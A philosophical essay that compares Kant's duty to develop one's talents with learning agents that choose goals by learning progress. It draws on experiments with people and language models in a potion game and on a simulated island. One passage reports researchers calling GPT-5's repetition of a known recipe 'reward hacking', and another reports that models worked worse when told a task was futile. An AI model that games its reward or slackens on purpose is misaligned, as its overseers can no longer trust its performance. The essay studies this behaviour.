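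The division is stricter in *Actor-Curator* (2026). The system learns to select training problems for a language model, but the learning algorithm, the model that scores answers and the procedure for generating them stay fixed.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that this pattern is general. They borrow the term "metacognition" from psychology for monitoring and directing one's own learning, and they find that self-improving agents rely mostly on fixed loops designed by people. Humans decide what the agent should learn, how it should learn it and how to measure its improvement, and the agent carries out the plan.

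In STaR, a language model attempts problems and then trains on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. People specify the problems and the procedure, and the model does not monitor its progress or change its approach. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has more control over its learning. It keeps track of its skills, proposes its own next tasks and writes new skills as computer programs, and it did better than agents following a curriculum designed by experts. However, it uses the same method to learn every skill and never revises that method.

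Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail in two situations. The agent may move into a new field where the old procedure does not apply. For example, the CURIOUS arm's test for success measures distances between objects, which would not help in learning chess. The agent may also outgrow the procedure, as when a language model becomes better at producing answers than at checking them. Both problems are plausible, but the case for giving agents more control rests largely on a few examples. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

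Liu and van der Schaar also consider whether a learning process can belong to an agent that a person programmed to carry it out. They answer that it depends on who makes the decisions during learning, not on who built the agent. CURIOUS does not clearly pass or fail this test. Nobody intervenes while the arm is learning, so it seems to choose its own goals, and it counts as doing so under the survey's definition of "autotelic". But Liu and van der Schaar class preset measures for selecting tasks as external control, even when they run automatically, and the CURIOUS formula is such a measure. The arm's results can change how often it practises pushing, but not the 300-test window, the random share or the use of progress as the criterion.

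## What counts as greater ability: Kant's maxim and average competence

MAGELLAN's agent practises the goals on which its competence is changing. The aim of this practice, as Gaven and colleagues define it, is a high average success rate over all the goals in the agent's goal space. Kant's duty of natural perfection also has an aim of this kind, since a person develops her powers in order to be fit for any end she may encounter. Both aims describe what it means to be more able, and one can compare them without asking why a person or a machine would try to meet them.

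### Preparing for ends nobody has chosen yet

Gaven and colleagues state their aim as finding the policy π that maximises

J(π) = the average of C(g) when every goal g in G is equally likely

Here G is the goal space and C(g) is the probability that an agent following π achieves the goal g. J is the probability that the agent achieves a goal picked at random from G. If there were three goals and the agent's competence on them was 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, J would be 0.6.

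Average competence, J, does resemble Kant's maxim. An agent with a high J cannot have concentrated on one goal, because any of the others may come up. The parents in Kant's *Groundwork* have their children learn many things, rather than train for a single trade, for much the same reason.

Gaven and colleagues tested something similar when they replaced all the training goals partway through. However, the new goals came from the same families as the old ones. An agent that had learned to grow one carnivore might have to grow another, but it would never face a new kind of task, as a child may if she later has to earn her living at something that did not exist when she was at school.

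Kant describes the same ideal in two other works. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), he defines culture as producing in a rational being an aptitude for "arbitrary purposes in general". "Arbitrary" translates *beliebig*, which here means whatever purposes the person likes, not purposes drawn at random. In his lectures on teaching, *On Education* (1803), he describes ability as a faculty adaptable to various ends. He says that circumstances as they arise, not the ability itself, determine those ends.

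Both works also consider how a person chooses purposes, which J leaves out. According to the *Critique*, skill is the chief condition for furthering one's purposes, but a full aptitude for purposes includes being able to *choose* them. This requires discipline, which frees the will from the "despotism of desires". Suppose Ruth learned Portuguese and bookkeeping as well as the piano, but could never resist the television. She would have many skills but lack part of the aptitude Kant describes. *On Education* adds moral training, so that the pupil chooses only good ends.

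J has no term for choosing ends. After training, the researchers supply the goals, so an agent that was very bad at choosing goals would score as well as one that was good at it, if both could carry out the goals they were given.

### How the count changes the score

Suppose a household robot has ten possible goals. Eight are ways of stacking boxes, and the other two are dressing a burn and bandaging a cut. Agent A always succeeds at the eight stacking goals and always fails at the two first-aid goals. Agent B always succeeds at both first-aid goals and four of the stacking goals, and always fails at the other four.

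| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking goals mastered | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| First-aid goals mastered | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average over the ten goals | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average over the two families | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A is the more able agent if every goal counts equally, and B is if every family of goals counts equally. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to first aid. A scores 1 − *w* and B scores (1 − *w*)/2 + *w*, so B scores higher whenever *w* is more than one third. Weighting goals equally sets *w* at 0.2, and weighting families equally sets it at 0.5.

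The designers can also change *w* by rewriting the list, even if neither agent learns or forgets anything. If they list injuries to the left arm and the right arm separately, there are four first-aid goals out of twelve, and A and B tie at 0.67. If they then add leg injuries, there are six out of fourteen, and B wins by 0.71 to 0.57.

Both ways of counting occur in the work on MAGELLAN. Because each goal in Little-Zoo includes the scene, growing a carrot beside a table and growing one beside a chair are two goals. Few scenes contain everything needed to grow a carnivore, so growing carnivores makes up only 0.1% of the goals, while grasping makes up 16%. These proportions are the same in the complete space of about 20 million combinations. An ability that depends on many things being present therefore gets little weight in J, however impressive or useful it is.

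Since 80% of the goals are impossible, no agent could score more than 0.20 on J. An agent that could only grasp things would score 0.16, which is four fifths of the maximum. Learning to grow every carnivore would add 0.001.

When Gaven and colleagues report their main results, though, they average the success rates for grasping, plants, herbivores and carnivores. The agent that can only grasp things scores 0.25 by this measure, and mastering carnivores would add another 0.25, so each carnivore goal counts 160 times as much as each grasping goal. This standard of ability differs from the one in the formal aim, but it is a sensible way to report results, because the formal average would hardly show whether an agent had learned the hardest tasks.

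Kant's phrase "any end" makes counting harder still. He remarks in the *Groundwork* that the principles of skill are infinitely many, because there are infinitely many possible purposes. We can't give every item on an endless list the same probability, because the probabilities must total 1, and they would total either zero or more than 1. Whoever does the counting therefore has to cut the list short or weight some ends more heavily than others.

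A continuous range of goals, such as all the spots on a table within a robot arm's reach, allows a uniform distribution, but the arm's average competence then depends on how one measures the range. Half the targets lie in the nearer half of the arm's reach if every distance is equally likely, but only a quarter do if every equal area is equally likely. An arm that is clumsy at full stretch therefore has a lower average competence when the range is measured by area.

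### What could settle the weights

One could weight each goal by how likely it is to come up. If A and B are going to work in a warehouse where someone needs a bandage once a year, first aid should get much less than a third of the weight, and A is the better choice. But Kant's maxim is meant for people who do not know which ends will become theirs. Giving equal weights does not settle the choice in that case, because a buyer who knows nothing about the robot's future could weight ten goals equally, which favours A, or two families of goals equally, which favours B.

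The stakes of a task also matter. Applying one bandage a year may be worth more than making a thousand neat stacks. Pappalardo and colleagues include the importance of each task in their formula for what to practise, but someone has to supply those values because a record of successes and failures doesn't contain them.

In *On Education*, Kant distinguishes accomplishments that are good for everybody, such as reading and writing, from those that are good only for certain pursuits. His example of the second is music, which he says we pursue to make ourselves liked. This distinction helps with abilities that serve many ends. Reading is a means to so many things that it would rank high on almost any weighting, so parents can know it is worth teaching without working out the weights. They cannot decide between stacking and first aid in this way.

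Kant also writes that education should develop people's natural gifts "in their due proportion" and in relation to their end. He does not say what the proportion is, but there is evidence that he did not want an equal one. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he credits the progress of trades and crafts to the division of labour and says that trades remain in the greatest barbarism where everyone is a jack-of-all-trades. So someone mediocre at all ten of the robot's goals would not obviously be his ideal.

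In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant is thinking partly of the human race. He says that skill can develop in the race only through inequality, because most people provide the necessities of life almost mechanically while others have the leisure for science and art. A society could be fit for every end even if each member could do only one thing. This would not satisfy the duty in the Doctrine of Virtue, which applies to each person separately, though that duty does not require anyone to practise all her abilities equally.

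### Sidgwick's objection

Kant described perfection as fitness to meet the requirements of duty in general. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that this notion is indeterminate until one states the other ends that people are to perfect themselves for. To say which of two people with different abilities is closer to perfection in this sense, one would first have to know their duties.

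Kant could reply that he deliberately left the matter open, since the duty has latitude. This is a good answer to the complaint that the duty does not tell Hanna whether to study medicine or the violin. But Sidgwick's complaint is about what makes one person more perfect than another, and permission to choose among abilities does not provide a way to compare them.

Still, Kant needs fewer comparisons than the objection suggests. If Ruth learns first aid and forgets nothing, she is at least as able as before on any weighting, and more able on any that gives first aid some weight. If she lets all her abilities decline, she is less able on any weighting. Kant needs comparisons like these to describe someone who neglects everything, and he can make them without stating any further ends. He can't make them when learning one thing means giving up another, as it usually does. J ranks A and B once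 someone has fixed the goals and their weights, but Kant's maxim does not rank them.

Judging abilities by their usefulness to other people would narrow the choice. Vogt notes in *Duties to Others* that someone who makes no effort to develop her talents will not really be able to benefit anyone. By this standard, being able to dress a burn probably counts for more than being able to stack boxes in four more ways. But this reply concedes Sidgwick's point, because it measures one's own perfection by the happiness of others, which is the other end Kant names.

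Judging perfection by usefulness alone also fits badly with the place of self-perfection in Kant's system. On Vogt's reading, the duty to develop oneself limits what a person has to do for others. Someone who devotes all her time and energy to research fails in her duty, and so does someone who devotes all her resources to helping people. If usefulness were the only standard, research would deserve time only insofar as it helped people, so it could not set an independent limit on helping them.

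The reply closest to Kant's text is that perfection means fitness for duty in general. This gives the idea a good deal of content, since duties include keeping promises and paying debts as well as making others happy, and a person needs a decent memory, some arithmetic and sound judgement to fulfil them. But self-perfection is itself a duty, and including it would make the definition circular, because people would have to improve themselves to become fit to improve themselves. Excluding it leaves a list of other requirements, which is what Sidgwick said was missing.

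Fitness for duty is also narrower than fitness for Kant's "all sorts of possible ends". Playing a Schubert impromptu is a possible end, but no duty requires it. If perfection meant only fitness for duty, Ruth's years at the piano would add little to her perfection beyond any improvement in her memory and patience.

Sidgwick is therefore right that Kant's idea of perfection includes no measure of how perfect someone is. This is a serious fault if perfection is meant to be an ultimate end from which people can work out what to do. It matters less if the duty is mainly a requirement not to neglect one's powers, because the relevant ends can then come from elsewhere, including the person's own choices.

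The same objection applies to J, because average competence is undefined until someone specifies the goals. Gaven and colleagues specify them and weight them equally, so their aim is fully determinate. But that precision comes from their decisions about which goals to include and how to count them, not from the idea of ability itself.

### Judgement and measured progress

For Kant, a person's choice of which powers to develop depends on the life she would like and whether she has the abilities for it. Learning progress is evidence of those abilities. If Hanna had practised the violin daily for two years without improving, she would have good reason to doubt that she belonged at a conservatoire. The evidence is imperfect, since beginners improve quickly at almost anything. Vogt also notes that nobody can be certain that the talents they have chosen are their greatest.

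People can't work out what sort of life they would like from how fast they are improving. Suppose Ruth's sight-reading has stopped improving, while her juggling gets better every week. A rule like MAGELLAN's would have her juggle, except in the share of practice it assigns at random. But she may reasonably keep working at her sight-reading, and accept a year of slow progress, because she wants to spend her evenings accompanying singers.

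MAGELLAN's rule makes more sense in its own setting, where every goal counts equally. But someone has to decide which goals to include before anyone can apply it, so the rule is not an alternative to Ruth's judgement about which abilities are worth having.

The ends a person should be fit for depend partly on the abilities she has chosen to acquire, because choosing a way of life changes which ends she is likely to pursue. Once Hanna is at medical school, she will have to stitch wounds and will probably never have to perform a concerto. In J, the probability of each goal stays the same whatever the agent learns. An agent that has mastered carnivores is no more likely to be tested on them than an agent that has never grown anything.

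### Judging agents that set their own goals

A fixed goal space limits what "any end" can mean. An agent that achieved every possible goal in Little-Zoo would have a perfect score, but only for the goals in that environment. It would still have only eight actions, and it could not sell the carrots or consider whether a goal such as growing a lion was wise.

Some systems generate their own goals, so their lists of goals can grow, but this makes their average competence harder to compare. An agent that sets itself only trivial goals can achieve all of them and score 1, while an agent that sets itself harder goals might score 0.4 on goals the first never attempted. To compare the two, someone has to choose a common set of tests.

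Colas and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their survey of autotelic agents. They say an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is often trivial to evaluate because its designers specified in advance what it should achieve. An autotelic agent, however, may develop more kinds of behaviour than the experimenter can list. They compare the problem to judging programs that generate images, where researchers often ask people for their opinions.

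Ideally, they would like people to interact with a trained agent, set it goals and find out what it is good at. Because this makes it hard to compare methods, they also list several indirect measures:

- how much of its surroundings the agent has explored;
- how well it achieves relevant goals that the experimenter kept out of its training;
- how quickly it learns a task that someone assigns to it later;
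- how it represents goals internally, and in what order it learned them;
- how well it copes with distractions, impossible tasks and changes in its surroundings.

None of these metrics measures fitness for any end. A robot could reach every corner of a room without being able to fetch anything from it. Colas and colleagues admit that tests on held-out goals are biased towards what the experimenter thinks is relevant. They also warn against treating success at later tasks as the real purpose of earlier learning, because people do not learn skills with one specific future task in mind.

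They accept that the evaluation has to be partly subjective. They expect such agents to produce more and more behaviour that people consider interesting, so people's interests help determine which abilities count. A robot that discovered ten thousand ways to scratch a table would have a large repertoire, but few researchers would find its behaviour interesting.

Human education is open to a similar bias. In *On Education*, Kant complains that parents usually prepare their children for the world as it is, however bad it may be, when they should prepare them for a possibly better one. An experimenter who takes test goals from current concerns does much the same. But a child grows up and can decide for herself which of her lessons were worthwhile. In the tests that Colas and colleagues describe, the experimenters choose the measures, and the agent's own view of which abilities are worth having,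 if it has one, does not affect the result.

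## Being driven to improve and being required to improve

An agent whose program already directs it to wherever its success rate is changing does not seem to need a duty to practise. An argument Kant made about happiness appears to explain why.

### Why one's own happiness cannot be a duty

Kant thinks that all human beings want, by a natural impulse, to be happy, by which he means satisfied with their condition and certain that the satisfaction will last. He concludes that it would be a contradiction to say they have a duty to pursue happiness with all their power. A duty constrains people to an end they adopt reluctantly, and they need no constraint to pursue what they inevitably want.

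Kant's word "reluctantly" makes more sense if it means that duties concern ends a person *could* fail to adopt, not that a duty exists only while she dislikes it. If Hanna's enjoyment of anatomy cancelled her duty to develop her abilities, she would acquire the duty again whenever she got tired. She could lose interest in every kind of study, so the duty applies to her even in a week when she needs no reminding. On Kant's view, she could not lose interest in being happy, so pursuing her own happiness is not a duty.

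People do neglect their own happiness. Ruth may put off going to the dentist until toothache ruins her summer. Kant can say that she never stopped wanting to be happy and only failed to do what her happiness required, so she needed prudent advice. It is harder to say this about someone who thinks so badly of himself that he no longer believes he should be happy. His friends may tell him that he ought to look after himself, but Kant can agree only indirectly, on the grounds that misery tempts people to neglect their duties.

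For Kant, no "ought" applies to holy beings, who need no constraint because nothing in them opposes reason. Human beings also need no constraint to want happiness, but this is because a natural impulse gives them that end without help from reason.

### An agent that always seeks competence

Suppose that designers built an agent that could not help seeking greater ability in every situation. Kant's reasoning seems to apply to it. The agent would inevitably have this end, so the end could not be a duty for it. The agent would resemble human beings, who cannot help wanting happiness, rather than a holy being, because the end would come from its design instead of its reason.

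Someone who merely loves learning still has a duty to develop her abilities, because Kant's argument exempts people from a duty only when they cannot lack the end. Ruth's friend Petra takes up a new language every year and has never had to push herself, but an illness or a bad teacher could destroy her enthusiasm. She therefore has the duty, even if she seldom notices it.

Existing competence-driven agents do not necessarily seek competence. The CURIOUS program directs a robot arm to modules where the arm's success rate is changing, and a changing success rate is different from ability. Only the researchers want the arm to become more able, since the policy is rewarded for hitting targets whether or not the arm improves.

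Kant's argument about happiness applies only to ends that an agent inevitably has. Competence is not an inevitable end for these agents, so the argument does not rule out a duty to pursue it. It does not establish such a duty either, because the agent must also be able to recognise a requirement and constrain itself by the thought of it.

### A skill that has stopped improving

Sam is forty and reads badly. He joined an evening class in September, when a page of the newspaper took him twenty minutes, and by Christmas he could read one in nine. It is now June, and a page still takes him nine minutes. The class bores him. He has also taken up darts, and he gets better at it every week.

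An agent in Sam's position that chose skills by learning progress would move nearly all its practice to darts. If it had four skills and used the settings from the CURIOUS experiments, reading would still get one attempt in ten, because the agent would sometimes choose at random. A skill that the agent had mastered or could never learn would get the same share.

Kant's duty leaves Sam latitude over which powers to develop, so he might decide, after thinking about it, to leave the class and spend his evenings on carpentry. But being bored is not enough reason to leave. Reading is useful for almost any end he might set himself, and he is still too slow to get through a contract or a medicine leaflet with any confidence. If he drops the class because it is dull, and then drops carpentry when that gets dull, he will be neglecting his duty. He has the same duty in June as he had in October, when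 he was improving and looked forward to the Tuesday class.

A person whose end is to read well can also take a lack of progress as a sign that something is wrong with the *method*. Sam could ask for another teacher, get his eyes tested, or swap the exercises for thrillers. Under a rule based on learning progress, an agent can only respond by choosing other goals more often.

Suppose Sam stops improving at darts too. With no progress on any skill, the CURIOUS formula divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to supply a fallback, such as choosing at random. But Sam would still have a reason to get better at something.

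If an injury had made it impossible for Sam to read any faster, the duty would not require him to keep trying, because Kant holds that the moral law unconditionally commands only what people can do. It is often sensible for the agent to move on too, since it would learn little from spending years on an impossible task. But when a skill is valuable and further improvement is possible, Sam can still have a duty to practise even if practice is not currently rewarding, whereas the agent would have no motivation to continue.

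### Adding a term for value or retention

A designer could reply that this difference comes from a crude formula. Suppose she has the program choose goals in proportion to

score(g) = |LP(g)| + v(g) × (1 − C(g))

Here v(g) is the skill's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(g) is the agent's competence. Suppose reading has a value of 1, a competence of 0.5 and no progress, while darts has a value of 0.1, a competence of 0.6 and progress of 0.30. Reading scores 0.50 and darts scores 0.34, so reading gets about 60% of the practice. Under the old rule, reading would have got only the random share.

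The new term also helps the agent retain skills. |LP| draws practice to a forgotten skill only until competence settles at the lower level. With the added term, low competence keeps attracting practice however long ago the agent lost the skill.

The drawback is that an equally valuable skill the agent could never learn would score 1 and take up more than half of its practice indefinitely. Researchers use learning progress largely to avoid this problem, so the designer would also need some estimate of which skills the agent can learn. That may be feasible, and an agent with good estimates might keep practicing dull but valuable skills more reliably than Sam does.

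The case of the stalled skill shows how a weight in a formula differs from a requirement, though it does not show that machines have to give up where people carry on. If the designer set the value of reading to zero overnight, the agent would stop practising, and by its own formula this would not be a mistake. If Sam woke up no longer caring whether he could read, Kant would say that he still had the same duty and was now more likely to neglect it.

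An engineer might say that the agent "ought" to practise reading, in much the same sense that a mechanic says a brake ought to grip sooner. Any obligation in these cases belongs to the engineer or the mechanic.

### Curiosity, rivalry and nature

People have drives too, which is the best reason to doubt that Sam and the agent are so different. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities of varying difficulty. They found evidence that people consider both how well they are doing and how fast they are improving. These signals can keep someone from wasting effort on an activity that nobody could learn, while still encouraging them to try difficult ones.

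Kant gives drives a large part in human development. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he looks for a pattern in history that none of the people in it intended. Human beings have no horns or claws, only hands, so they have had to work out for themselves how to get food, shelter and safety. They also have what he calls "unsocial sociability". They want company, but each of them wants their own way and expects the others to resist. This opposition overcomes their laziness, and vanity, greed and the desire for power drive them to seek rank among people they cannot stand but cannot leave.

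Kant thinks that without these unpleasant traits, people would have lived like contented shepherds, as good-natured as their sheep, and their talents would have stayed hidden. He compares people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each must reach past the others for light, whereas a tree with plenty of room grows crooked. In the *Critique of Judgement* he goes further and describes culture as the end we have reason to attribute to nature in the case of human beings.

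The mechanism is plausible even if nature has no purposes, since need and competition do make people acquire skills they would not otherwise have bothered to learn. Designers of autotelic agents do something similar when they build in a signal that produces ability as a by-product. A violinist who practises only to outdo her cousin need not have musical ability as her end, just as the robot arm does not have competence as its end.

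If Kant is right that drives push people to develop their skills, and also that they have a duty to develop them, then a person can have both a drive and a duty to do the same thing. So we can't show that an agent has no duties just by pointing out that a built-in signal moves it. The argument that a machine can't have duties because it is "only following its program" therefore fails.

But it does not make the drive itself a duty. Kant says that art and science had made his contemporaries highly cultured, and that they were perhaps too civilised for their own good but still far from moral. So on his account, rivalry can develop people's talents without any of them adopting self-perfection as an end.

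Curiosity can still help someone fulfil the duty. Suppose Sam asks his teacher for a book about famous darts players because he knows he keeps reading when he wants to find out who won. He is using his curiosity as a means to an end he has adopted for another reason. If the curiosity runs out, he will still have that end but will need another means to it.

In his preface to the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant suggests a way to tell whether a pleasure is someone's reason for acting. He is answering philosophers who claim that people do their duty for the satisfaction it brings. He replies that this is circular, because nobody can look forward to the satisfaction of having done their duty unless they already recognise it as a duty. He distinguishes pleasures that must come first for a person to act at all from those possible only for someone who already accepts the moral law.

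Ruth's delight when she finally gets a difficult passage right does not depend on any thought of duty, and a small child could feel it. If she would not practise without this delight, it is her reason for practising. She might also feel a quiet satisfaction at having kept practising through a dull winter because she ought to, and that satisfaction would make no sense without the duty. In practice the two feelings may be mixed, and Ruth may never find out which of them kept her at the piano.

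### How people choose goals when nothing depends on it

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people choose goals when nobody rewards them for learning. They had 175 university students play an online game as apprentice alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions and then guessed its ingredients in order. Four of the potions needed two ingredients and the other two needed four. The flask filled if the guess was right and stayed empty if wrong. Players earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, and they did not know they would later be tested on all six.

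The researchers suspected that the usual measure of learning progress leaves something out. Someone trying to open a combination lock gets closer with each wrong combination, although their success rate stays at zero. Molinaro and colleagues call this *latent* learning progress. For a potion that the player has not yet made, they calculate

latent measure = 1 − (sequences tried / sequences possible)

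and they set the measure to zero once the player has made the potion. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences, so after nine different wrong guesses the measure is 0.25. Low values mean that the player is close to a solution.

Players tended to choose potions they had been failing to make and for which few sequences were left. A model that combined the latent measure with the player's success rate best explained an estimated 63% of the players, compared with only 12% for a model that combined the success rate with ordinary learning progress.

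This helps explain why players persisted with goals on which their results had not changed at all. They needed no sense of duty, because they could tell that they had fewer wrong answers left to try. Sam might feel similarly about his reading if he noticed that he now stumbled over fewer kinds of word, even though a page still took him nine minutes.

After learning all six recipes, some players began to cycle through them, as if checking that they still remembered them. The latent measure cannot explain this, because it is zero for every potion that a player has made. The behaviour does not show that the players felt obliged to maintain their skills. They had rounds left to fill, and they may have suspected that a test was coming or just liked watching the flask fill up.

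Eight players did the opposite and kept to a few potions they could already make. They got 67% of their attempts right while they were choosing what to make, but only 46% on the test. The largest group, of 75 players, got 59% right while choosing and 86% on the test.

Other experiments suggest that people sometimes persist for poor reasons. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) found that people were biased towards goals on which they had already made progress, and so did worse than an agent that looked ahead. If Sam were still in his reading class two years from now, it might be mainly because he did not want to have wasted the first year.

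### Language models in the same game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the potion game into text and had five language models play it 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments. The models could see the results of all their earlier attempts. The averages for the models and the original players were as follows:

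| | Correct when choosing freely | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as in the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and then kept making the same potion. Its median test score was about 17%, the score for knowing one of the six recipes. A program that chose its goals by learning progress would have moved on soon after mastering that potion. So GPT-5 was not competence-driven here in the sense that CURIOUS is, and it behaved more like the eight players who kept to what they could already do.

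Molinaro and colleagues see this as a sign of "reward hacking", or exploiting a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions described a game about creating potions and did not ask anyone to learn all the recipes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly every recipe, repeated its choices about as often as people did, and sometimes cycled through all six potions. Even so, its scores varied much less between runs than people's scores did between individuals.

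Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its score to 99% when it chose freely, but only to 32% on the test. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser. It got 27% right when choosing freely and 18% on the test, and it repeated its choice 84% of the time. Molinaro and colleagues warn that models released since then may behave differently.

They also tested the models on a game in which players fill a net with one kind of sea animal and lose their catch if they switch to another. People tend to stick with their first choice too long after a better one appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this tendency far more strongly, switching goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Persistence alone is poor evidence of a sense of duty, since nobody would call this behavior dutiful.

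### Agents left alone on an island

In the potion game, models still had to choose a potion in every round. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave agents no task. They put 13 agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents read descriptions of their surroundings and typed commands to move, jump, and carry and throw things. Every hour the island reset and the agent started a new session with only its own notes. The opening message was "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, the program told it to continue.

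The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes, bowled with the rock and tested how objects moved. One laid out a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions, but never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours. Another celebrated a record of 50 juggling cycles, then worked out from the timings that the cube had never been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

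The agents also learned. Cloos and colleagues gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents that had no notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the highest peak, while the new ones put 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, but only two of the new agents did. Building more than two towers required extra cubes, and most of the experienced agents had discovered that they could produce them by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

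Experience did not help the agents build a taller tower, and some did worse because they had written down something false. But six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) similarly reports that language models, like rats in classic psychology experiments, can learn from exploring without a reward.

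The agents on the island had some direction, since their instructions described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of learning. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this description and saw no clear difference in the range of things they did. But those agents still had the memory files, including one meant for techniques and knowledge, which itself hints that learning is expected. Agents running on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude did far fewer kinds of things, even with the description. The drive to explore therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the developer trained the model.

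These agents come closer than the robot arm to Kant's picture of someone setting ends, because no formula selected their goals and they stated their aims in words. The juggling agent also held itself to a standard when nobody was checking. But that standard belonged to a game, and a player can drop a game's rules by ceasing to play, whereas Sam cannot get rid of his duty that way. If a person spent 25 evenings in a row making pictures out of cubes and tried nothing else, Kant would want to know whether she had a good reason for being content with that.

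### What behaviour can show about being bound

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session and correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with the quality of its work. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the task was meaningless or the effort futile, the models reported less motivation and did worse work. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave *as if* they have motivation, which is as much as the evidence supports.

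Sam would probably slacken too if someone told him that his efforts were pointless, but on Kant's view he would still have the duty. An agent's behaviour therefore cannot show whether it has a duty. Duties bind even people who ignore them, so failing to practise does not show that an agent has no duty. Nor does faithful practice show that it has one, since a well-chosen value term would produce the same behaviour.

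Behaviour can rule out some explanations. For example, the players who went round all six potions were not choosing by learning progress alone, latent or otherwise. Behaviour can also show whether an agent has abilities that self-constraint requires. An experimenter could check whether the agent keeps working at a valuable skill when it is making no progress, whether it looks for a better method, and whether a good objection leads it to give up an aim. Consistent failure on all these tests would be strong evidence that the agent could not constrain itself by the thought of a requirement, and so that Kant's duty could not apply to it.

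Passing would be harder to interpret. Language models learn from text by many people who talk about what they ought to do, some of whom act on it. A model could reproduce this pattern without recognising any requirement. Asking it about its motives would not help much, since its answers would come from the same training.

Kant thinks that a person discovers her freedom when she feels the pull of her inclinations and still has to judge that she can, at that moment, do what the moral law commands. He does not infer from people's behaviour that they have duties. A student wondering whether he ought to go to class does not look up his attendance record. He makes that judgement while deciding, and an observer cannot make it for him.

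A critic may say that Sam's sense of obligation is just another product of his upbringing, so he is more like the agents than he thinks. This would be a reason to doubt that Sam has a duty, but not to think that the agents have one.

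## Whether Kantian autonomy limits which ends may be chosen

If Sam has a duty to develop his abilities, there is at least one end he ought to have whether he wants it or not, so governing himself cannot mean being free to aim at anything he likes. But this duty alone does not settle whether reason rules out any ends, or whether it matters how Sam uses his abilities.

### From a self-given law to ends

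Several of Kant's claims combine into a general argument that autonomy limits ends:

1. An autonomous will gives itself a law through reason, and this law binds it.
2. The law applies to maxims.
3. Every maxim includes an end.
4. So the law applies to the ends people adopt, as well as to what they do to achieve them.
5. Some maxims cannot be universal law because of the ends they include, so reason forbids those ends.
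6. Nobody can rationally will to be indifferent to certain other ends, so reason requires those.

Any end that reason neither forbids nor requires is optional.

Step 5 forbids fewer ends than one might expect. The borrower who makes a false promise has a maxim that fails, but his end of getting some money is not wrong, since he could pursue it by borrowing and repaying the money. In most familiar wrongs, the fault lies in the means. An end is forbidden only if every way of pursuing it would be wrong. For example, a woman's aim of seeing her sister humiliated would be wrong even if she told no lies and broke no promises in pursuing it.

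Kant's supreme principle for the Doctrine of Virtue permits an end only if it could be a universal law for everyone to have that end. A person who aims to humiliate others fails this test. If everyone had that aim, others would aim to humiliate her too, and she cannot rationally will that because she depends on their goodwill.

Step 6 needs more support than step 5. In section VI, Kant says that fitness for universal law is only a negative principle, one that forbids contradicting law in general. His case for required ends therefore depends on his further arguments about humanity and indifference, which have gaps. Someone could consistently hold that autonomy forbids some ends but requires none.

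Optional ends, such as gardening, playing the cello and collecting stamps, probably account for most of what people do. Kant's one condition is that people must subordinate these ends to the ends they ought to have. Ruth may take up gardening, but not on the principle that nothing, not even a neighbour's accident, will ever interrupt it.

Forbidden ends also limit what people must do to pursue the required ones. Kant says that the duty to promote other people's happiness covers only their *permitted* ends. He adds that a person may decline to provide things that others consider part of their happiness if she disagrees and they have no right to them. So nobody has a duty to help a burglar break into a house, even if it would make the burglar happy.

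### What self-perfection settles by itself

The duty of natural perfection requires people to adopt one end, the development of their talents, and rules out a principle of neglecting them. If the duty exists, it is a counterexample to the claim that reason can never determine what a self-governing person should aim at. But it is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds that claim, because Kant already assumes in arguing for the duty that reason has authority over ends. Someone who thinks that reason can only identify means will say that neglecting one's talents is at worst imprudent.

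The duty also places few limits on what people may use their abilities for. Suppose Irena, a burglar, speaks three languages, climbs well, and can draw a house's floor plan from memory after walking through it once. She also studies subjects that are no use in burglary, because she thinks people ought to develop themselves. She does not violate Kant's duty of natural perfection.

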